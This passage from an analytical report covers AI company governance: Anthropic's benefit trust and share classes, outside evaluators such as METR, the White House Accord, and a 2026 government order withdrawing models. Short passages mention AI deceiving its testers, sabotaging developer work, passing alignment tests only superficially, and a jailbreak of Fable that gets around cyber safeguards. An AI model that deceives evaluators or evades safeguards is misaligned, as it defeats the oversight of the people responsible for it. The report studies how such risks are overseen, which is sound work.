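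Anthropic designed the trust for extreme events and long-range issues, and did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. For example, the trustees could make sure that the company's leaders had a long-term incentive to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, instead of putting speed to market above everything else. Anthropic never presented the trust as a way for the trustees to stop or delay a particular model.

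Anthropic's founders also believed that a company can lead on safety only if it leads in technology and sales, so a trustee who shares their view may be reluctant to stop a release. The trust's legal purpose is to see that Anthropic balances profit with its mission and the interests of those it affects. It doesn't require trustees to disregard profit on safety questions, whereas OpenAI's agreements require this of its directors.

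Anthropic phased in the trust's powers because it thought young companies work best with simple governance and wanted a chance to correct mistakes. It called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend the arrangement to others.

### Selling shares without selling control

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each, above its expected range, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares. When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) announced a total of 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion at the offering price.

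*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares. At $83 a share, each holding was worth about $20 billion, so a 10% fall in the price would cost each founder about $2 billion on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave each with roughly $4 billion. Anthropic has also put about 5% of its stock, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into a Public Benefit Fund. Charitable pledges this large make founders less likely to protect the share price for personal gain, but they also give founders who care about the value of their donations another reason to protect it.

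Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the five classes of stock the company now has. Anthropic filed it in October, before the terms of the sale were final.

| Class | Holder | Voting power | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share, up to 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google, and the Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires it | Same as Class A |
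| F | One share, held by a company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of general votes, including elections of directors whom the trust doesn't choose | None |
| T | One share, held by the trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve adding founder control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Until then, holders of common stock had elected two directors and investors with preferred stock had elected one. The founders now normally decide all three seats through their Class F share.

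Founders of technology companies often keep control when they sell shares. At Anthropic, this removes one source of commercial pressure, because investors can't vote out the board if the company delays a profitable model for a year. But they can still sell their shares, and a falling share price would reduce the wealth of founders and staff and make it harder to raise money for computing power.

The founders could also lose control if they disagree. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, it follows the vote of the Class A shareholders. The founders are most likely to disagree about a serious question, such as whether safety justifies an expensive delay, and a deadlock would then give investors the deciding votes on any question before the stockholders.

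Class T has no expiry date, but Class F disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Staggered terms make it harder for an outsider to take over the company quickly. They may also make it harder for the trust to change the board quickly, unless it can still remove its own directors mid-term.

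### When employees vote on a director

The trust's right to choose four directors has an exception. The board's nominating committee can send the appointment of a "designated" director, or the removal of one without cause, to a vote of the employees' Class E shares. Removal without cause means removal that isn't based on misconduct or neglect.

1. The trust selects someone for one of its seats, or decides to remove a director who has done nothing wrong but whose judgement it no longer trusts.

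2. If the case concerns a designated director, the nominating committee decides whether to refer it to the employees.

3. The employees vote. The founders can't vote in this ballot, since they hold no Class E shares.

4. If the employees side against the trust, its candidate stays off the board, or the director it wanted to remove stays on.

A disagreement about releasing a model would not normally count as cause for removal, so the employee vote covers the kind of removal that trustees might attempt in a safety dispute. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

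Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the nominating committee, which can contest the trust's choices. Companies listed on Nasdaq usually need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is exempt because the trust elects most of its board, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules.

Boards normally appoint their own committees, so four directors who shared the trust's view could probably change the nominating committee's membership before it referred anything to the employees. All four seats would have to be filled, and all four directors would have to agree.

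### Who can change or dissolve the trust

Morley and his co-authors described three ways to change the trust as it stood in 2023. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees. The lawyers called this last route a kind of "failsafe" to protect stockholders, and the required supermajority was to grow as the technology became more powerful.

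Stein-Perlman, a critic who follows AI companies' commitments, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the failsafe, which lets a supermajority of shareholders override the trustees, might leave the trust with no real authority. Anthropic had not said how large the supermajority had to be, and a few big investors might have been able to supply much of it. Amazon and Google had both invested large sums in the company. Stein-Perlman later obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware and reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that overriding the trustees took 85% of the shareholders' votes.

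The argument that the trust was powerless looks weaker given the 85% threshold, which would have required investors to be nearly unanimous. But investors tend to become unanimous when a decision threatens to destroy much of their money, and the trustees could easily have been trying to make such a decision.

By October 2026 the charter contained no shareholder override, as loops found. It allowed the trust's stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust consented and several classes of shareholders approved by a supermajority. Delaware company law also offers some protection, since it generally gives a class of stock its own vote on a charter amendment that would damage its special rights. Anyone trying to bypass the trustees would therefore have to change the trust itself, under an agreement that Anthropic had not published. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might limit which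 directors the trustees could choose.

The share offering changed who could use an override. Amazon and Google's Class N shares have no vote on general matters, and the Class A holders together have at most 49.9%. If general votes still required an 85% threshold, no vote could pass without the founders' 50.1%, and the founders would also need about 70% of the remaining votes. According to Mowshowitz, the decisive alliance is now between the founders and the employees, who vote as staff and have no general voting majority of their own.

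Investors acting alone therefore have much less chance of dissolving the trust than critics once feared. The people best placed to overrule it now work at Anthropic and own much of its stock. Seven founders and a workforce can also organise more easily than 85% of a scattered group of shareholders. The trustees and stockholders can still agree on changes, but the founders hold most of the stockholder votes there too.

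Anthropic has planned for the possibility that someone hostile to its mission obtains the Class T share. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions in that case. However, there would no longer be an independent body to hold them to those provisions, as was intended.

### A dispute over one release

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in three weeks. The trustees think the safeguards are inadequate, and the chief executive disagrees. Nobody has publicly tested the trust this way, so the times below are guesses.

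| What the trustees can do | Possible time | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Learn about the launch and ask for the test results | Days | Anthropic can withhold some information |
| Advise the executives and the board to wait | Days | They can reject the advice |
| Ask the directors to order a delay | Days to weeks | Directors must use their own judgement, and the trust's directors may be too few or disagree |
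| Fill an empty seat with someone more cautious | Weeks to months | The nominating committee may be able to refer the appointment to the employees |
| Replace directors who won't order a delay | Weeks to months | The committee may be able to refer a removal without cause to the employees |
| Wait for the new majority to order a delay or replace the chief executive | Days, once it exists | Employees may threaten to leave, and the founders may try to overrule the trust |

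The trustees' best chance is to persuade somebody in the first week. If they fail, the model will probably be on sale before their legal powers can have any effect. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the first warning about it.

Even a full board might not decide whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on that question. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies the trust and its trustees authority over day-to-day management and strategy. By contrast, the summary of *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, describes the trust as able to stop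 company decisions.

That description fits one case. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the trust must approve Risk Reports that rely mainly on the danger from rivals' models. Even then, Anthropic can avoid a veto by offering a different justification or amending the policy.

Replacing the board might still be worthwhile after the model had gone on sale, because new directors could restrict or withdraw it and choose a chief executive who would be more cautious with the next one. But once customers depended on the model, withdrawing it would cost the company more than delaying its release would have, so the trustees would be asking for a larger sacrifice than the one management had already refused. And if the model could do serious harm in its first weeks, or if someone stole it, replacing the board after release would be too late.

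### The empty seats

The trust has often been short of members. In December 2023, months after Anthropic named the first trustees, Jason Matheny left to avoid conflicts of interest with policy work at the RAND Corporation, which he led. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. His departure left only Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson on a body designed for five. In late October 2026, one of the five seats was still empty.

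Matheny and Christiano left for respectable reasons. They were also the two trustees whose work was closest to AI policy and safety, and people with that expertise are likely to have conflicts of interest or job offers from governments. Christiano now sits on the nonprofit board of Anthropic's main rival.

Of the original five, only Shah was still a trustee by October 2026. He chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. The other trustees then were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Stubbs joined shortly before Anthropic filed its prospectus (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

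These four are accomplished people with little obvious need to please Anthropic. Bernanke dealt with a financial crisis in which waiting for certainty would have been disastrous, and that experience may be relevant. But none of them has had a career in AI alignment, so they depend on Anthropic's staff or outside advisers to judge whether a model has learned to deceive its testers. Mowshowitz thinks the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

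The trust was slow to elect directors as well. Its forerunner, a committee that Anthropic wrote into its investment documents in 2021, was due to elect its first director in 2023. Jay Kreps, a software executive, took the trust's first seat the following year. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official under President Trump, came later. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic pointed out that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. Drug companies can't sell a product until a regulator allows it, so he may be more patient about delays than most executives.

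Narasimhan's arrival appears to have given trust-elected directors a majority for the first time. That majority lasted little more than a month, because Kreps resigned in May, presumably over a conflict of interest, and his seat was still vacant in October. His departure left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other shareholders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and an investor, Yasmin Razavi. For at least four months before Anthropic filed to sell its shares, the trust therefore lacked the majority it had a right to. Under the charter in force just before the offering, the chief executive could break a tie, so Dario Amodei could have decided the matter if the three trust-elected directors had voted to stop a model and the other three had disagreed.

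The trustees had the power to fill the vacancy. Good candidates may have been hard to find, since they need to understand the industry without working for a competitor or major customer. But the trust's main power is to appoint directors, so it loses most of its influence when it leaves a seat empty, and the months before a record share sale were an odd time to do so.

Outsiders had trouble following this. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not say who had elected him, and loops worked out by elimination that the trust had.

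### Influence through advice

The trustees may have done more by advising Anthropic than by electing directors. Anthropic says they advise its board and leaders on critical decisions, particularly those involving AI's risks and effects on society. They reportedly receive advance notice of launches and reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Claude Mythos. If so, they favoured caution about a commercially valuable model, and the company did what they wanted.

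This example is encouraging, but it was not a hard test of the trust. The trustees encouraged a limit on the release and management adopted it, so nobody learned what would have happened if management had refused. Anthropic's leaders might have limited the release anyway. Advice from a body that can replace the board probably carries more weight than advice from consultants, but this case doesn't show how much more.

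According to *The Filing* from thesythesis.ai, the trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report. This right could help trustees who lack technical knowledge, because they could get a second opinion without first winning an argument with the company's researchers. The trust's right to be consulted about changes to the RSP is weaker, and did not keep the pledge to pause in place.

### What a power of appointment is worth

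Defenders of the trust can fairly reply to critics that it was never designed to rule on individual model releases. Five part-time trustees should not be deciding whether a model's test results are good enough. Directors can spend more time on the company and question its managers in person, and they owe it legal duties. Shareholders in other companies don't approve individual products either, yet chief executives pay close attention to a shareholder who can replace most of the board. If Anthropic's executives know they could lose their jobs for ignoring a serious warning, the trust might influence releases without ever intervening in one.

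This defence works only if the executives believe the trustees would use their power and would win. Stokel-Walker quotes Frazier calling the trust "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen" and the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the mission, or might raise doubts about the trustees' independence. The trustees have since chosen their own successors, but the doubt remains because people usually elect colleagues who think as they do.

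Anthropic could answer some of the criticism by publishing the trust agreement and the voting agreement. Without them, outsiders had to rely on a lawyers' summary of the thresholds, the trustees' duties and any restrictions on their choices. Confidentiality may be justified for details about individual people or contracts, but it is much harder to justify for the general rules for overruling a body that Anthropic created on the public's behalf. Secrecy also weakens the trust's deterrent effect, because outsiders can't tell whether a trustee who didn't act chose not to or lacked the power.

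The trust is among the better protections against commercial pressure when judged by its trustees' incentives, because they lose no money if Anthropic stops a release and investors don't choose them. But the trust relies on directors and executives to act, and they are still exposed to that pressure. Directors elected by the trust may hold Anthropic stock, executives hold a great deal of it, and both work in a company whose stated strategy depends on staying near the front of AI development.

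### Employees as a check, and as a channel

Employees have some of the qualities of a good independent check. They know the models better than the trustees do, and many joined Anthropic because of its mission. They can notice when executives describe a problem too optimistically. The petition at OpenAI showed that staff do not always want to go faster.

Employees could also protect the mission from the trust. Future trustees might care more about growth, or give in to a government that wanted a model released quickly, and try to remove a cautious director. If the nominating committee referred the removal to the employees, they could keep that director on the board. A purpose trust that has no beneficiaries and whose trustees choose their own successors needs oversight, and people who work with the models are a better choice for this than outside investors.

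But many employees have much of their wealth in Anthropic's shares. Class E stock has no economic rights, yet the person voting it may also own Class A shares or expect to receive some. If a hypothetical employee has $3 million in shares and expects a long delay to reduce the price by a fifth, supporting a director who favours the delay will seem to cost her $600,000. She may support the director anyway, but she faces the same kind of loss, at the same time, as the founders and executives whose judgement she is supposed to check. In the terms of the beta-factor model, the employee vote reintroduces a common cause of failure that Anthropic had taken some trouble to keep away from the trustees.

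OpenAI's staff revolt of 2023 shows how strong pressure from employees with a financial stake can be, though money was probably only part of the reason for it. Such pressure need not always favour speed. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its November delay, so employees who supported the delay and owned shares also gained financially. Financial interest and safety conflict when a delay is longer, or when a withdrawal sends customers to a competitor, and an independent check would be most useful in those cases.

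Employees can reject a director the trust has chosen, or keep one it wants to remove, but only if the nominating committee asks them to vote. They can't call a vote on a model release themselves, so they can't use their Class E shares to delay a launch that worries them. If they are worried about the share price, however, they can help the founders block a trustee who would delay a launch. Employees would be a better check if they could call a secret ballot to make the board review a release.

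## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

OpenAI's safety committee and the trustees of Anthropic's LTBT learn about a new model mainly from the company that wants to release it. An outside evaluator can examine the model or the company's records directly. If the evaluator owns no shares and takes no fee, it loses no money when a launch is delayed. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both brought evaluators further into the business than before, and six companies promised the White House they would use outside auditors. But none of the published terms lets an evaluator block a model's release, so an evaluator's influence depends largely on how the company responds to findings it dislikes.

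### Three jobs for an outsider

Outside evaluators may test a model shortly before release, review the company's written argument that its models are safe, or work inside the company for weeks or months.

Pre-release testers usually see the least. The non-profit METR does all three jobs, and its *Updates* include pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Such tests can run close to the launch, as when METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before its release. Sato, who works at METR, later said that METR had cut some details from its public account, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, but that no cut affected its conclusions. METR has argued since January 2025 that testing before release is not enough, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it.

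A reviewer of a risk report sees more of the company's reasoning, including its evidence about monitoring and how staff use the model, but starts from material the company has selected. An embedded evaluator has ongoing access similar to an employee's and can look for things nobody thought to put in a report.

| Job | Who chooses and pays | What the evaluator sees | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
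| Testing before release | The developer invites the evaluator; METR gets free use of models | The model | A summary, sometimes without confidential details |
| Reviewing a risk report | Anthropic chooses, after consulting its board and the LTBT; its review rules don't mention fees | A nearly complete version of the report, and answers to some questions | Its own commentary, without confidential information |
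| Working inside the company | The developer invites the evaluator; METR took no payment for its autumn 2026 work at Anthropic | Internal tools, data and staff, within limits | Its conclusions; Anthropic can remove sensitive evidence |

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, executives decide what to do about the findings, and no outside finding obliges them to stop.

### When Anthropic must invite a reviewer

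Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) requires outside review only when a Risk Report both covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could double the pace of AI progress, and is "significantly redacted" in its public version. Redactions are significant if they prevent readers from judging whether to agree with the company's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can each decide that redactions are significant. Many employees also see the full report and can object if the public version leaves out too much.

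Tying the requirement to redaction makes sense because anyone can review an unredacted report. But the requirement also depends on Anthropic concluding that it has a highly capable model, and Anthropic did not say it had met that threshold until November 2026. METR's earlier reviews were therefore voluntary on Anthropic's part.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers in consultation with the board and the LTBT. Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, and they should have reasons to be candid. An organisation whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies' continued business would not qualify. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people involved in the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers may not be related to, live with or be romantically involved with anyone at Anthropic. The policy's examples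 of close relationships don't include friendship.

The reviewer gets a fuller report than the public does. Anthropic can withhold from the reviewer only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. It can also cut trade secrets and private or dangerous information from the public version. The reviewer says publicly whether the cuts are reasonable and whether they matter to any disagreement. The reviewer can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

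The timing is weaker, because the formal outside review can begin after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already decided that development or release may go ahead. The two executives approve a Risk Report before they send it to the board and the LTBT. The outside reviewer receives it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the LTBT consider a report, and that it may require this later.

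### Reviews that changed the report

METR's early reviews led Anthropic to improve its arguments. In an October 2025 pilot, METR read drafts of Anthropic's report on the risk that a model secretly sabotages its developer's work (METR, 2025). METR asked for further evidence, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. It then reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, after seeing the original without redactions (METR, 2026).

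A May 2026 review by METR was more critical. Anthropic had argued in its February Risk Report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research, but the review found that the evidence did not adequately support this (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought too small and too crudely worded to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

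METR wrote that, with only the report to go on, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. The absence of such reports is reassuring, but a company can get that evidence only after releasing the model.

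METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. By then Opus 4.6 had been on sale for about three months, and METR did not recommend withdrawing it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

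In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He regarded this access as the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and called on governments to require other leading companies to grant it too. He compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

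Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that the evaluators' access had begun. Six METR employees received company hardware and workspaces. They could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions. But it can require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

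Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. It was also in early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. OpenAI began its own embedded assessments the following month.

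A month before the access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority for the job. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges thought that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the legal standards of independence for accountants. The company can also take away any power METR has, which a bank can't do to its supervisor.

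The objection about independence is serious, but METR's record suggests that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic does. It publicly rejected the evidence in the February report, and it has found weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. It also doesn't need AI companies' fees, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it depends on their cooperation, because an evaluator that loses its access has much less to report. That could make it reluctant to challenge a company over a borderline case, even without a financial motive.

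The objection that the evaluators lack authority is harder to answer. Anthropic invited them in and could end the arrangement. Ending it after such a public promise would embarrass the company, which gives METR some protection, but the embarrassment would do Anthropic much less harm than a long delay to an important model.

Companies also have a legitimate reason to limit access, because every outsider who holds their secrets gives thieves another target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

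### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

The fullest example of this kind of work is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which examined how much AI was speeding up AI development. The work started on 12 August, before Amodei's commitment, and ended on 29 October. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on it and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic let METR use its models for free, and METR used them mostly to analyse data.

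Anthropic also gave METR test scores for unreleased models and internal figures on training. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this was more than METR had expected, though the company could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It also learned when each model had become available to most employees, which matters because a model can help build its successor for months before the public hears of it, or without the public ever hearing of it.

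METR's main measure was an index that combines the results of many benchmarks.

| Question | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| How much faster have Anthropic's index scores risen since October 2025 than before? | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| What do other ways of analysing the same data give? | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| What if the analysis includes other developers' models? | 1.4 times |
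| How fast is Anthropic improving its models on well-specified tasks, considering all the evidence? | About twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR |
| How much of the current acceleration is due to AI? | Perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty |

Most, but not all, of the METR team supported the estimate of about double. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, but METR gave these answers little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for the training run, and the experiment may fail.

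A doubling is also the threshold in Anthropic's policy, but METR measured something slightly different. It compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy's baseline is the pace from 2018 to 2024. The policy's threshold also concerns what a model could do, while METR's figure includes other causes, such as hiring. If the overall pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. A company that wanted to deny reaching the threshold could cite that difference. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' findings alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

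### What the public report left out

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant to give early warning.

METR could make that criticism because it had read the private version. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly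 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate, so it fell some way short of deception. But it left out the uncertainty where it mattered most, since a factor of two would trigger new obligations. An outsider could not have known this without access to both versions.

Readers of METR's assessment face a similar problem. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and used it to cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say where it relied on the removed evidence, and could state its broadest conclusions freely. But much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation "much more than would be ideal".

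Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since there would be little sense in slowing one company down while publishing information that speeds up others. But the details are also commercially valuable, so Anthropic would have wanted to keep them secret even if they posed no danger, and outsiders can't separate the two motives. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them acceptable in exchange for getting the assessment at all. He backed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena the company.

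### What Anthropic did next

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. One reason it gave was its overall rate of progress, which METR had just estimated. The assessment may have made it harder for Anthropic to keep saying that it had not yet met the threshold. But Anthropic had already warned investors that it might be close, so METR may have affected only the timing.

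It is even less clear whether METR influenced the six-week training delay at the end of November. The delay fits METR's findings, but critics and lawmakers were pushing in the same direction, as Amodei had in his own earlier proposals, and METR had not called the current models too dangerous to use.

Amodei and McCandlish, who receive such a finding and decide together whether development can continue, are founders who each hold shares worth about $20 billion at the offering price. METR's independence improves the information they receive but does not reduce what they would lose by acting on it.

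### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies agreed to four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits and board scrutiny.

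The White House added deadlines in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) puts the deadline for minimum standards on internal controls at 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors about a month before they have to settle the minimum standards. They may sensibly want an auditor's help in writing the standards, but they can also choose auditors without knowing what a strict one would have to demand.

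If an auditor hired under the Accord concludes that a model isn't safe to release, the auditor can tell the managers and perhaps the board. If they disagree, the company can release the model anyway, because the Accord is voluntary and none of the announced steps gives an auditor the power to prevent it. The auditor could resign, but the company could then hire another. Unless the auditor's contract allows publication, the public might never hear about the objection. The White House has considered making the Accord binding, which would make it harder for companies to ignore the duty to hire an auditor but would not by itself require them to follow the auditor's advice.

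### From a finding to a stop

There is no clear public case of an outside evaluator's finding delaying a release on its own. One of the closest cases came in 2025, when Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic did more work on the model, then released a later version with a system card that disclosed the advice. But Anthropic also wrote that its own staff had made largely the same observations, so it might have done that work anyway.

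Outside advice can also affect the tests a company runs before release. METR reviewed the methods OpenAI used to test gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish and could not recall afterward. In October 2025 METR published its recommendations and described how OpenAI had responded to them. Better tests give a company more information for its release decision, but they don't necessarily delay the release.

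Anthropic writes in its own policy that it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. Developers could then no longer approve their own arguments, and a negative finding would stop a model if the law also barred developers from proceeding without approval. In November 2026, Amodei included auditing and embedded evaluators among his five principles for legislation, along with speed limits on AI that improves itself.

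In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the science is ready for much of this. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a model that scores well on alignment tests may only have learned to do well on those tests. She supports a role for outside evaluators but thinks talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature. A law that gave evaluators a veto today would replace the company's private judgement with the evaluator's. That would remove the financial conflict, but the decision might still be wrong, and outsiders would still have trouble checking it.

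A narrower trigger might avoid part of this problem. Even without a complete science of alignment, an evaluator can notice that a company has withheld essential test results, skipped a safeguard it promised, or made public claims more confident than its private analysis supports. A company could agree in advance that a written objection on one of these grounds would suspend a release, for example for two weeks, while the board prepared a public answer. The board could still overrule the evaluator, but it would have to do so openly and before customers came to depend on the model.

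Even this modest power would give a company a stronger reason to choose a lenient evaluator, because a strict one could cost it money. In a field experiment in Gujarat, India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully once the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them. Anthropic's rules against financial interests and close personal ties exclude some unsuitable reviewers, but Anthropic still chooses among the rest.

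## Government powers to stop a model

A company can release a model despite an outside evaluator's objections, but not when a government with the power to stop the release orders it to halt. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and since August the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict or recall a model. By October the United States had what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called a de facto licensing system for AI models, under rules that the administration had not published.

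Government officials don't answer to a developer's investors, so their power to stop a model should be less exposed to commercial pressure than that of a company's own committee or trust. But officials have aims of their own, and much of what they know about a model comes from companies.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who defend computer systems. That Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, even an employee at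 its American offices. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, which Amazon researchers had used on Fable. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told the government about it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it had a financial reason to keep quiet, although it also develops its own models.

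The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened before the letter arrived. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar", said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official told *Politico* that export controls were a last resort after hours of begging. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some software and fix the flaws.

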